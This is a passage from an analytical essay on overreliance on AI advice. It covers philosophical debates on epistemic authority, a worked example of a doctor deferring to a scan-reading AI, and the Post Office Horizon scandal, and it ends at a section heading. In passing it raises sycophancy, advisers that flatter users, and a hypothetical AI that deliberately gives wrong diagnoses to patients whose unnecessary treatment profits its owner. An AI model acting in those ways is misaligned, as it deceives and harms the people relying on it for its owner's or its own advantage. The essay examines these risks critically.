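Several features of language models encourage too much trust. They write fluently, arrange their answers as an expert would, and may supply citations. They can state an invented fact in the same tone as a true one. Research that Ibrahim and colleagues cite found that people interpret unhedged statements as confident. Training can make this worse, because the people who rate a model's answers often prefer those that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. Sycophancy adds to the problem, since people check an answer less closely when they agree with it.

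Users also contribute to overreliance because they find it hard to predict from a model's successes where it will fail. For example, somebody who has watched a chatbot write an excellent wedding speech may expect it to be equally good at inheritance tax. They would be less likely to expect this of a human speechwriter, because a job title gives people an idea of what someone is competent at, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one.

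People may also stop checking a system that they don't much trust. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that people rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. When a task demands more attention than they have, they may accept the output by default. A social worker with sixty cases and an AI that drafts her reports could have serious doubts about the drafts and still sign them because she has no time to check them. Design can also encourage overreliance, for instance if a program doesn't show how uncertain an answer is and lets the user accept it with one click. People who don't much enjoy effortful thinking are also more likely to overrely.

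Researchers have documented these effects, but mainly in simple tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues note that most experiments on AI advice used systems that choose one label from a fixed set, and the few that studied reliance on language models mostly asked people whether factual statements were true or false. Applying these findings to a person who spends three weeks discussing his marriage with a chatbot requires some extrapolation. There is no single moment when he accepts or rejects its advice, and the chatbot may have influenced him mostly by affecting which questions they discussed.

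### From unchecked answers to harm

Individual harms are easy to find; one of the lawyers' briefs, for example, cited six cases that a language model had made up. To see how common such incidents are, Ibrahim and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms and near-harms from AI of all kinds. They gave the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents to three language models and counted an incident as overreliance only if all three agreed, which they did for 147, or about 11 per cent. The yearly number rose as AI spread, but overreliance's share of all incidents stayed roughly steady over the decade to 2025. These figures give little reason to think that overreliance is growing faster than other problems with AI.

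The 11 per cent figure is rough. One member of the team classified 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers and agreed with them on 78. The reviewer accepted about 70 per cent of the models' overreliance labels. The published check also contains a discrepancy, since the sample should have included 50 incidents that the models had labelled as overreliance, but the results give the proportion as 37 per cent. Ibrahim and colleagues say that the labels are good enough to describe trends but that stronger claims would need more checking.

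Their category is also wider than the false prophet concern. The instructions to the models included people who became inattentive because they trusted the automation. A driver who reads his phone while the car steers itself would count, although he hasn't obeyed anyone's advice. But the database can't include people who followed bad advice and never found out. Judges and opposing lawyers discover invented court cases by looking them up, but no one can check what career a graduate would have had if a chatbot hadn't talked her out of medicine.

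Following a wrong answer isn't always a mistake in judgement. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 90 patients in 100 correctly, while an AI diagnoses 98 correctly. If she always follows the AI, she makes two errors instead of ten. Both would count as overreliance if the term means accepting a wrong answer, even though following the AI reduced her errors. Ibrahim and colleagues also define overreliance as relying on a system beyond its capabilities, which avoids this problem. But they bring it back by proposing to judge reliance by results, so that people overrely if they use the AI and don't get the outcome they wanted. Incident reports show that people came to harm after relying on AI, but not how often the same people would have done worse without it.

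### Harm at scale

A doctor who is wrong about a drug endangers her own patients, but an AI system that makes the same error in 500 hospitals endangers patients at all of them at once. Ibrahim and colleagues expect this kind of shared failure to be a particular problem in health care, infrastructure and public safety, where many organisations may buy the same product. They also give a financial example, in which several trading systems misread the same news and prices crash. The reasoning is sound, but both examples are hypothetical. The likelihood of such failures depends on how many organisations use one system and whether any of them still checks it. If even a few of the 500 hospitals had a pharmacist review unusual doses, they would have a good chance of noticing the error and warning the others.

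Slower harms might not involve an identifiable error. In randomised experiments that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, people who wrote with the help of a language model produced less varied ideas and more similar phrasing, even after they no longer had the model. This is evidence that an AI can influence many people in the same direction without instructing them, but it doesn't show that they come to regard it as an authority or that a society loses its ability to think for itself.

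Ibrahim and colleagues are more worried about the loss of skills. They argue that language models pose a greater risk than calculators, which have made people slower at mental arithmetic without doing much damage. Calculators are highly reliable and replace one narrow skill, whereas language models still make mistakes and affect reasoning, writing and judgement together, which are the abilities people need to notice those mistakes. The point about mistakes becomes weaker as models become more reliable, although Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the remaining errors would then be harder to detect. The point about the range of skills affected does not depend on reliability. Somebody who has lost the ability to weigh an argument has no ready way to catch a bad one, whereas somebody who can no longer do long division can still notice that a bill is far too high.

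They accept that there is little empirical evidence about overreliance on language models, and that the known harms are often isolated cases. They attribute this partly to a lack of suitable ways to measure overreliance, and argue against waiting for problems to become common, especially where the damage is slow. Poor measurement is a good explanation for the missing evidence, but it isn't itself evidence of harm. The case for acting early is strongest for harms that would be hard to undo. A hospital can replace a faulty system in months, but if it has stopped training people to read scans, it may need a decade to rebuild that expertise.

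## The case that deferring to a better judge is reasonable

Airline passengers can't check the pilot's judgement of the weather, and few patients can check a surgeon's reading of a scan. A shopkeeper who adds up takings on a calculator doesn't redo the sums by hand. Few people would criticise them for this. They would do worse if they insisted on their own judgement, and the passengers would endanger everyone else on board. In the handbook chapter *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) quotes C. S. Lewis's estimate that people hold 99 per cent of their beliefs on authority.

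Following advice that one can't check is not a fault in itself. If an AI is the better judge, people who refuse its advice will make more mistakes than people who take it, and those mistakes may harm others. For example, a radiologist who overrules a better system out of pride will miss tumours that the system would have caught.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Preemptionism, the strongest form of this view, began as a theory of political authority. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, held that a legitimate authority's directive replaces people's own reasons, and Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) explains preemptionism with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. He may be in a hurry or worry about a fine, but if he accepts the law's authority, he doesn't weigh these things against each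 other. He stops because the law requires it. Similarly, a patient who accepts her doctor as an authority on rashes believes the diagnosis because the doctor gave it. She still remembers what she read online, but she doesn't count it for or against the diagnosis.

Zagzebski thinks people should treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that believing what that person believes is more likely to lead them to the truth than working it out themselves. According to Baril's review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski also counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities. An AI that reads scans better than doctors do could presumably qualify too.

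The main argument for this view, which Raz gave and Zagzebski adopted, is that someone who knows an authority makes fewer mistakes than she does can match its record only by following it every time. Suppose she instead makes up her own mind first and then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. She makes mistakes only as often as the authority where the extra weight changes her answer, but she still makes them at her old rate where it doesn't.

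Zagzebski also cites experiments in which rats do better than people. A light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red the rest, and the subject predicts the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. People try to match the pattern by choosing green about 75 per cent of the time, and they are right 62.5 per cent of the time if their guesses are otherwise random.

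### A thousand diagnoses

Suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether a scan shows a tumour, in 1,000 cases. The AI is right in 95 per cent of them and the doctor in 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 760 cases and both are wrong in 10. They disagree in the other 230, and the AI is right in 190 of those.

If the doctor always defers to the AI, she gives 950 correct answers. If she overrides it every time they disagree, she gives 800, the same as she would without it. If she overrides it in a random half of the disagreements, she gives 875, which is still 75 fewer than if she always defers.

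Overriding the AI helps only if the doctor can pick out cases in which it is more often wrong than right. Lackey suggests that people would do better than the rats if they followed an authority except when they were certain it was wrong. Whether they would depends on how reliable their certainty is. Suppose the doctor feels certain in 60 of the 230 disagreements and is right in 20 of them. Her certainty is informative, because she is right in a third of these cases, compared with 17 per cent of all disagreements. But if she acts on it, she gains 20 correct answers and loses 40, so she ends up with 930. She would have to be right in more than 30 of the 60 to do better than if she always deferred.

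Lackey also suggests following the authority except when one *knows* it is wrong. Under that policy, overriding the authority is never a mistake, since nobody can know something false. But the doctor can't apply the policy reliably, because the 40 cases in which she was certain and mistaken felt the same to her as the 20 in which she was certain and right.

### Weighing the expert's word instead

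Lackey thinks a person should treat an expert as an adviser, whose word is evidence to weigh with everything else the person knows. Her model is the expert witness in a trial, where a jury often hears experts from both sides and then reaches its own verdict. Jurors would have little to do if they had to believe what an expert told them.

She points out that the track record argument doesn't require people to set their own reasons aside. They could weigh everything and still give the expert's opinion enough weight that it always outweighs the rest. The 1,000 cases support this. Based on their records, the odds are 19 to 1 that the AI is right and 4 to 1 that the doctor is. When they disagree, the odds in the AI's favour fall to 19 to 4, which is the same as 190 to 40. A doctor who weighs the two opinions correctly therefore follows the AI every time, just as she would if she ignored her own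 opinion.

But by weighing the AI's answer against her own, she also learns how confident to be in each diagnosis. When she and the AI agree, their answer is right about 99 per cent of the time, but when they disagree, the AI's answer is right only about 83 per cent of the time, so she might order another test. A doctor who had set her own opinion aside would be 95 per cent confident in every diagnosis. Jäger describes a more general version of this argument, in which an authority's agreement and a person's own good reason together support a belief better than the authority's word alone. This seems a clear advantage of weighing, at least when there is time for another test.

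Lackey's other objections concern authorities who don't deserve the role. A woman brought up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their leaders are her best guide to the truth, because the group gave her the beliefs she judges with. Zagzebski's test would then make it rational for her to believe them. Jäger answers that this objection fails against definitions that require an authority to actually know more than the follower. Jäger is right, but such a definition doesn't help the woman, because she can't see that her leaders don't meet it.

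Absurd advice is also a problem for preemption. Zagzebski says that if a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient can stop regarding him as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient could recognise the advice as absurd only by weighing it against what she already knew, which preemption rules out.

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* offers a better defence, arguing that an expert's judgement replaces the layperson's own reasons only within the expert's field. The layperson can still reject that judgement if, for example, other experts disagree or it contains a contradiction. She shouldn't reject it merely because it sounds absurd, since true claims often sound absurd to outsiders. One of Grundmann's examples is a rope tied tightly round the equator. If the rope were made 12 metres longer, it would stand about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most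 people would expect it to stay very close to the ground.

Grundmann also gives the main objection to weighing. An expert has usually considered the layperson's evidence already, so a layperson who adds it to the expert's verdict may count it twice. If she departs from the expert's view as a result, she probably moves away from the best reading of the evidence. The weakness that made her need advice may also affect how she weighs. Lackey, who accepts that this argument has some force, gives the example of a man who is bad at noticing sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If he weighs her opinion against his own, the same weakness affects his weighing.

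Grundmann himself limits this objection to cases where the layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on something outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. He thinks these conditions usually hold between laypeople and experts. Jäger is less sure that experts have considered everything. He tells the story of the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called it nonsense, told him to fly another way at 5,500 feet, gave no reason and took off.

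Grundmann's conditions probably hold less often when someone consults a chatbot about her own life. If she asks whether to leave her husband of twenty years, she knows much about the marriage that she hasn't told the chatbot, and two sensible people who knew all of it could still disagree about what she should do.

Lackey's alternative also has a weakness when applied to AI. Lackey suggests that when laypeople can't tell which of several disagreeing experts is more reliable, they can still judge which one explains things clearly, listens well and is open to their concerns. These may be useful signs in a hospital ethics consultant. But a chatbot can be clear, patient and attentive whether or not its answer is right, so someone choosing an adviser this way could easily choose a false prophet.

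### When the mistakes coincide

The example assumed that the doctor's mistakes and the AI's are independent, but they may not be. For instance, an AI that learned from doctors' past diagnoses may have picked up their blind spots. The table compares independent errors with the two extremes, keeping the AI right in 950 cases and the doctor in 800.

| | Independent errors | The doctor also misses every case the AI misses | They never miss the same case |
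|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 230 | 150 | 250 |
| AI right when they disagree | 190 | 150 | 200 |
| AI errors the doctor could catch | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong answers they agree on | 10 | 50 | 0 |

Always deferring still gives 950 correct answers in every column, and always overriding gives 800, but the columns differ in how much the doctor could add. If she misses everything the AI misses, she can't catch any of its errors, and her agreement is no reason to be more confident in its answer. If they never miss the same case, any answer they agree on is correct, and she could in principle catch all 50 of the AI's mistakes by investigating every disagreement.

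The AI's errors may also cluster in one kind of case. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have metal implants, which blur the scan. The AI is right in only 60 of these cases but in 890 of the other 900. The doctor is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, and within each group her errors are independent of the AI's. The totals are the same as before, with 950 correct answers from the AI and 230 disagreements, and the AI is right in 190 of them. But among the patients with implants they disagree 44 times, and the AI is wrong in 32 of those cases. If the doctor decides for these patients and defers on the rest, she gives 970 correct answers.

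To discover this, the doctor would need separate results for patients with implants, or a colleague who had noticed the pattern, because the overall figure of 95 per cent doesn't show it. That figure also depends on the mix of patients. If half of a clinic's patients had implants, the same AI would be right only 79 per cent of the time, and the doctor would do slightly better without it.

### Deferring to a machine

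Benjamin Lange applies the philosophers' dispute to machines in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He thinks some AI systems can be epistemic authorities because they are reliable and better placed to know, and that they perhaps don't need beliefs to qualify. He also sees why preemption might appeal more with AI than with people, since a system built for a narrow task doesn't get tired and can improve faster than a human expert.

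He still rejects preemption, because he thinks the usual objections to it are stronger for AI. A human expert working beyond his competence may hesitate, contradict himself or break the rules of his profession, whereas an AI may show no such warning signs. Where AI systems also select what people read, they can shape the beliefs people would use to judge them, so users could end up in something like Lackey's closed community without having joined one. And a doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict has no medical reasons left. This last objection applies better to an AI that reads scans than to a chatbot, which will give reasons on request, though they may be unsound.

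Lange proposes that people should treat an AI's output as one strong reason among others. If the system has a proven advantage, they should defer to it by default. They should hold back or reconsider in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A human or AI of comparable reliability disagrees.
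- The user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

In the 1,000 cases, the doctor's disagreement alone wouldn't be enough reason not to defer, because she is much less reliable than the AI, but the trouble with implants would be enough once somebody had spotted it. In practice this is close to Grundmann's position, since both philosophers recommend following a proven authority most of the time and watching for particular signs of trouble. They disagree about what happens to a person's own reasons while that person defers.

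Lange thinks his rule also keeps human experts in practice, since they must stay alert for exceptions. That is optimistic, because telling doctors to stay alert may not keep them alert if exceptions are rare. He argues more convincingly that human oversight, usually defended on moral grounds, also helps accuracy, because somebody has to notice when the default no longer applies.

He concludes that few current AI systems easily meet the standard. They would need sustained accuracy in their field, continuing checks on their reliability, and a way for users to detect the exceptions. Medical imaging systems with a narrow task and rigorous clinical trials come closest.

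*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further and denies that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions. Even if "expertise" is the wrong word, that doesn't settle whether people should defer to these systems. A nurse should usually trust a thermometer's reading, even though the thermometer has no expertise.

These arguments are about what to believe, but the false prophet concern is also about what people do. An AI's good record of diagnosing tumours gives a patient reason to believe its diagnosis. But she can't decide from that record whether to have an operation that might lengthen her life and make it worse, because the decision depends on what she cares about. Baril adds that on moral and religious questions, working out one's beliefs for oneself may be part of living well. If so, a person could have good reason not to defer even to a reliable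 authority. What Jäger calls "Socratic" authority might suit these questions better. A Socratic authority helps people see how their own reasons fit together, and may not give them an answer.

### Hopes for wise AI advisers

Some writers hope to build AI advisers that deserve to be followed. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber imagines advisers that people trust, that use reliable methods for finding the truth, and that share enough common ground for people and other AI systems to trust their reasoning. He is particularly interested in their advice about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. If such an explosion is dangerous, he expects good advisers to warn everyone, and people would know that everyone else had been warned too. The resulting public agreement could stop the race towards it. Advisers to rival governments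 could also help them find agreements that benefit both sides.

In this story, widespread trust in AI advice prevents a catastrophe. Goldhaber insists that developers must not build the conclusion he expects into the AI advisers, because nobody could trust advisers built that way.

He acknowledges several risks. The advisers might flatter people and entrench what they already believe. AI companies have a strong incentive to make their products play down catastrophic risks. Many groups will claim to be building truthful AI, and the public may not be able to tell which of them are. Building a trustworthy adviser may also take much longer than building a clever one. He assumes that the advisers' answers are good, but says it may be too hard to check whether their advice is wise. This is a large assumption, since it is most of what the critics dispute.

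The shared methods he wants would make it easier for advisers to agree, but advisers who all reasoned the same way might also make the same mistakes, like the doctor who misses every case the AI misses. A billion people whose advisers all agreed might then have little more evidence than one person with one adviser.

Other proposals are for "AI intellectuals" that would provide the strategic analysis people now get from commentators and think tanks. Supporters compare them with the people they would replace, most of whom have never had their predictions scored and might refuse if asked, whereas an AI could be tested. Supporters accept that strategy is harder to verify than mathematics, and suggest starting with a system perhaps twice as good as the best humans and using its advice to decide whether to go further. The comparison is fair, and it weakens any objection that would apply equally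 to newspaper columnists. But forecasting tests only cover questions whose answers eventually become known, so an AI could predict elections and oil prices very well and still give bad advice about which risks a country should accept.

### What the argument needs

Deferring to a better judge is reasonable only if people have some way to know the judge is better. The doctor could rely on the 95 per cent figure because somebody eventually found out which patients had tumours. Nobody keeps such a record for advice about marriages or wars. Lackey cites the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argues that there is no independent, uncontroversial check on who is a moral expert. People looking for an adviser on such questions must judge the candidates with the same limited knowledge that made them want advice.

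The adviser must also have no aim that conflicts with the aims of the people it advises. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey describes experts who prey on the people who trust them. A good record doesn't rule this out. An AI could be right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and reserve its 50 wrong answers for patients whose unnecessary treatment would profit its owner. An honest system that made 50 mistakes would have the same score. Zagzebski, as Baril summarises her, argues that we have reason to presume people are sincere because most of us naturally tell the truth unless we have a special reason not to, and other people are basically like us. This reasoning doesn't extend to a chatbot, especially one whose training rewarded it for pleasing people.

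Finally, somebody has to be able to notice when the adviser fails. Passengers can't check their pilot, but examiners test him, a co-pilot monitors him and investigators study every crash. A person who has relied for years on a single source that nobody checks is in a much worse position. Lackey points out that if he loses faith in it, he will have almost nothing to fall back on, because he will have gathered little evidence of his own.

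Critics can therefore accept every number in the 1,000 cases and still worry about false prophets. They doubt that anyone will have such numbers for the advice that matters most, or will know whose interests it serves. Defenders of deference can fairly answer that people often lack this information about human advisers too, since few patients know their own doctor's error rate. That is a good reason to keep better records on doctors, but a patient can't use it to decide which of two unmeasured advisers to believe.

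## The case that the authority lies with people and institutions, not the machine

Some critics think that people obey machines mostly because an institution makes them, and that calling the machine a prophet draws attention away from the people responsible. For example, a driver who gets a speeding ticket from a roadside camera usually pays it, even if he is sure that the camera misread his speed. He pays because the police can take him to court, where the magistrates will probably believe the camera.

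### Who stands behind the machine

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, gives the political version of this argument. He thinks the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the executives building the systems they warn about, and that warning of catastrophe lets them present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment and little regulation. Meanwhile, he says, public debate drifts from questions that governments could settle now, such as how employers may use software to manage staff, to how to control a mind that doesn't exist.

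One of O'Sullivan's examples is the Amazon warehouse, where handheld devices calculate workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind. Workers follow the device because Amazon pays them and could stop, not because it seems to know better than they do. O'Sullivan therefore suggests political remedies. Unions can negotiate over such systems and demand the right to audit them. Citizens don't need to know how predictive software works to decide whether the police should use it, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

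O'Sullivan is more convincing about warehouses than about motives. A company can profit from a true warning, and many people who give this one don't sell AI. Knowing who benefits from talk of superintelligence also doesn't help a patient decide whether to believe a chatbot about her medicine. If the device does dismiss workers automatically, it may already be hard to say which manager made the decision.

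Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reach a similar view with less suspicion. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without acting on their own. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species", as they say both utopians and pessimists do (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). A new AI method has little effect until it becomes a product and organisations then change how they work. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan stresses the large gap between a capable model and a useful product. People make decisions at each stage, so they have many chances to keep control. According to Aalborg University's summary, Narayanan and Kapoor think existing institutions are sufficient to keep people in control.

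The case that authority lies with people and institutions doesn't depend on AI remaining weak. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it strange that interest in the original essay surged after the release of GPT-5, apparently because the model had disappointed people. More capable models therefore don't refute the case, unless organisations also lose control of how they use those models.

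Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, the prediction does little to answer the false prophet concern. The driver who followed his assistant into the flood thought following its directions was in his interest, and the finance minister thought the same about cheap loans.

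### What Horizon did

The strongest evidence for the institutional view comes from the British Post Office, a state-owned company. Around 2000, it installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run many of these branches. They entered each sale and payment into Horizon, which calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If a sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office generally made them pay the difference.

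Software faults made some of these figures wrong. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, rang the Post Office helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000, and it doubled as she followed the instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting because she had signed accounts that she knew didn't balance. The Post Office owned the computer system, claimed the missing money and brought most of the prosecutions itself.

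Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In the previous 11 years there were 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon came into use in 1996. The rate rose from about eight a year to more than 50. The Post Office could have taken this increase as a sign that something was wrong with the accounts, since so many sub-postmasters were unlikely to have suddenly become thieves.

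### How its figures became proof

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer was operating properly before they could use its records. Christie (2023), in *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, traces the rule's repeal to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform and provisionally proposed in 1995 to drop the rule without replacing it. The Post Office also wanted it repealed. The Law Gazette describes the worry that prosecutions might fail merely because evidence didn't meet the rule's technical requirements. Parliament repealed the rule in 1999, with effect from 2000, when the Post Office's Horizon system was being introduced in branches across the country.

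Since then, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. This saves time when nobody disputes the evidence. But a sub-postmaster who disputed it had to find a fault in a national computer system when the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records. The campaigning website Post Office Scandal points out that courts could presume a computer had been working merely because it looked as if it had, and the defendant then had to prove otherwise.

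Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster in Surrey, tried to challenge the computer evidence against her at her trial in 2010 and had her own expert witness. The jury never heard about a bug that Fujitsu had documented a few weeks earlier. It convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

Her case suggests that the presumption was only part of the problem. The old rule wasn't very demanding. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working, so the Post Office could probably have found somebody to vouch for Horizon. Sub-postmasters needed the error records and other sub-postmasters' complaints more than they needed the old rule. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it severely criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew.

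### How long correction took

The trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, but the Post Office carried on prosecuting. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office sacked the independent investigators Second Sight and ended its mediation scheme in 2015. It then spent more than £100 million of public money fighting a group of sub-postmasters in the High Court.

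They won in 2019, when the judge found that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely robust. Most of the convictions stood until 2024, when Parliament quashed hundreds of them by statute after a television drama had made the scandal famous. This was 15 years after the first press report and about 25 years after the first convictions.

By 30 September 2026, the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Some cases remain open. The Department for Work and Pensions, with the Post Office's support, prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefits fraud, and Computer Weekly (2026) reported in July that the reviews of those prosecutions were behind schedule.

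The Post Office has also resisted a similar claim about Capture, a simpler program that some branches ran from floppy disks, without a network, before Horizon. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

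### Reform of the presumption

The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, but the next attempt to remove it failed. In February 2026, a group of peers proposed that courts admit disputed computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable, unless nobody could reasonably challenge it. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate. But she thought the proposal was too broad, because it would cover text messages, emails and doctors' records and could bring the criminal courts to a standstill. She saw a stronger case for changing the rules where a conviction rests solely or mainly on computer evidence.

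Lord Arbuthnot, another of the campaigners, replied in March with examples the minister herself had sent him. French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German courts require systems to have passed formal tests. He pointed out that criminal justice still functions in both countries. His answer weakens the objection, though it doesn't show how strictly those courts apply their rules. Levitt's narrower category would probably have covered many of the Horizon cases while excluding most text messages, so it is a sensible place to start.

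According to Parallel Parliament, the peers withdrew their amendment on 10 March after Levitt indicated that she would work through the rules of court instead. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *20 March 2026 minutes* contain no item on computer evidence. That was only one meeting, but the chair expected other court reforms to occupy the committee for months. The Victims and Courts Act became law in May without the peers' clause.

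American rule-makers are also moving slowly. In its May 2026 *Report to the Standing Committee*, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action for now on a proposed federal rule for machine-generated evidence. The committee had revised the proposal and wanted to study it further.

### Who believed the computer?

Horizon had little or no intelligence, and it never argued with anyone or flattered them. Many sub-postmasters didn't believe its figures, because they had counted the cash themselves. They paid the shortfalls it showed anyway, because the Post Office could end their contracts or prosecute them. For them, Horizon had practical authority but not epistemic authority. This supports the institutional view, since a machine's output can ruin even people who disbelieve it if a sufficiently powerful organisation enforces it.

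Others did believe the computer, including jurors and some neighbours and Post Office staff, who accepted its figures over the word of people with no criminal record. The institution gave the figures their authority, but it could do so partly because people assumed that computers add up correctly. Courts would hardly have convicted hundreds of people on the memory of a single Post Office clerk. O'Sullivan's kind of explanation leaves out that an institution has more power over people when outsiders trust its machine.

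Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, doubts the false prophet concern for a different reason. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are much harder to persuade than most writers assume. If our ancestors had believed whatever they heard, others would have exploited them until listening did more harm than good. People therefore evolved ways to sort good information from bad, which he calls "open vigilance". They compare a claim with what they already believe, judge the arguments for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. When these checks fail, people usually keep their existing views, so they reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. Experiments on algorithm aversion fit this prediction.

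Mercier's evidence includes propaganda, advertising and election campaigns, which mostly have small effects or work on people who already agree. He also thinks people often profess beliefs without acting on them. Many Americans said they believed a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child abuse ring, but hardly any of them did anything about it, though one man went there with a rifle. If Mercier is right, a user who calls his chatbot a god won't necessarily obey it.

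Mercier has since applied this view to AI, arguing with Felix Simon and Sacha Altay in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. The supply of false stories already exceeds what people want to read, so adding more should change little. Crude fakes already serve their makers well enough, and there is little evidence that personalised messages are much more persuasive. But these arguments concern disinformation, not advice that people ask for.

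Mercier's theory also suggests how such an adviser could get past people's defences. If people trust sources that have been right before and seem to mean well, they will tend to trust an assistant that has given them good directions for a year and is always kind. They can judge its record on directions fairly well, but they are much less able to judge its intentions, which depend on training decisions made inside a company.

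The Horizon case fits Mercier's account quite well. The sub-postmasters had the most to lose and the best evidence, and they were the hardest to convince. The Post Office had reasons to want the figures to be right, because otherwise it would have had to repay the money and admit that its new system was faulty. Some of its staff knew about the faults, and the organisation kept dismissing people who reported them, so it would be wrong to say that the computer fooled the Post Office.

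### When the machine advises the institution

People who hold the false prophet concern can accept all of this about Horizon and still say that capable AI would make the problem worse. The Post Office used a machine against outsiders. Suppose its managers had instead asked an AI which shortfalls to investigate, whom to prosecute and how to answer complaints, and couldn't follow its reasoning. An inquiry would then find no manager who had understood that the evidence was false, and no email in which somebody decided to hide it. Each person could truthfully say that they had relied on the system. Kulveit and colleagues predict a failure of accountability in governments, and this is how it might look in a single organisation.

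British police forces are about to test a mild version of this. Prosecutors must give the defence any material that might reasonably undermine the prosecution's case or help the accused. Under reforms announced in July 2026, police will use AI to sort and summarise this material, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Officers need the help because an average fraud case now contains more than four million documents.

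Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* describes how an AI told to look for knowledge of a fraud might find every document containing "fraud" or "scheme" but miss a dull email that would have cleared the defendant. The prosecutor may not understand why, because a private company designed the system and can treat the details as trade secrets. Rebecca Smart, a criminal lawyer quoted in Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*, fears a "computer says no" culture in which people treat flawed output as neutral and beyond challenge.

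The Horizon prosecutions also depended on a failure of disclosure, but in that case people had the damaging material and didn't hand it over. If an AI leaves out the crucial email, there may be nobody who knew about it, and the defence can't easily ask for a document it doesn't know exists.

A defender of the institutional view would answer that an organisation still bought the system and decided how much of its work to check. Parliament could make that organisation liable for the result, as employers are liable for their employees' negligence even when no director knew about it. This seems right about blame. Liability would also give police forces a reason to test the system on old cases where they already know which documents mattered. But an organisation can pay damages without learning why its system failed, and a force that can't find the fault may repeat it.

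Horizon also shows that holding people accountable can be slow even when they are easy to identify. The Post Office's former general counsel faces a disciplinary tribunal over allegations that she failed to co-operate fully with the public inquiry, which had no adequate means of compelling her to give evidence because she lives abroad. The police investigation was still running in 2026. An AI adviser would make this kind of accountability harder, but it already worked poorly without one.

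The Horizon scandal favours the view that the authority lies with institutions. It shows that people can suffer from a machine's authority even when the machine is neither clever nor persuasive, and that the remedy has to include power for those who challenge its figures. It gives much less support to Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in existing institutions. Courts, ministers and the Post Office's own board all failed to stop the prosecutions when they had the chance, even though the faults were in accounting software that engineers could examine.

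Horizon is weaker evidence that an AI could lead an institution to act against its own interests. Following the computer suited the Post Office, at least until compensation was due, and taxpayers have paid most of that. The finance ministry that borrows itself into a crisis on an AI's advice would be harming itself, and the Horizon case doesn't show that an organisation would keep doing that.

The sub-postmasters could at least count the money in the till, so many of them knew that Horizon was wrong and kept fighting. If a government followed mistaken advice about its debts, there might be nobody who could tell the advice was wrong until the money ran out.

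## Whether people follow AI advice they should reject

Psychologists can put people in much the same position as the sub-postmasters by having a machine contradict an answer they have just given. In several recent experiments, most participants deferred to the machine. How strongly this supports the false prophet concern depends on how much participants knew about the question and whether anyone told them when the machine was wrong.

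### A robot that disagreed at random

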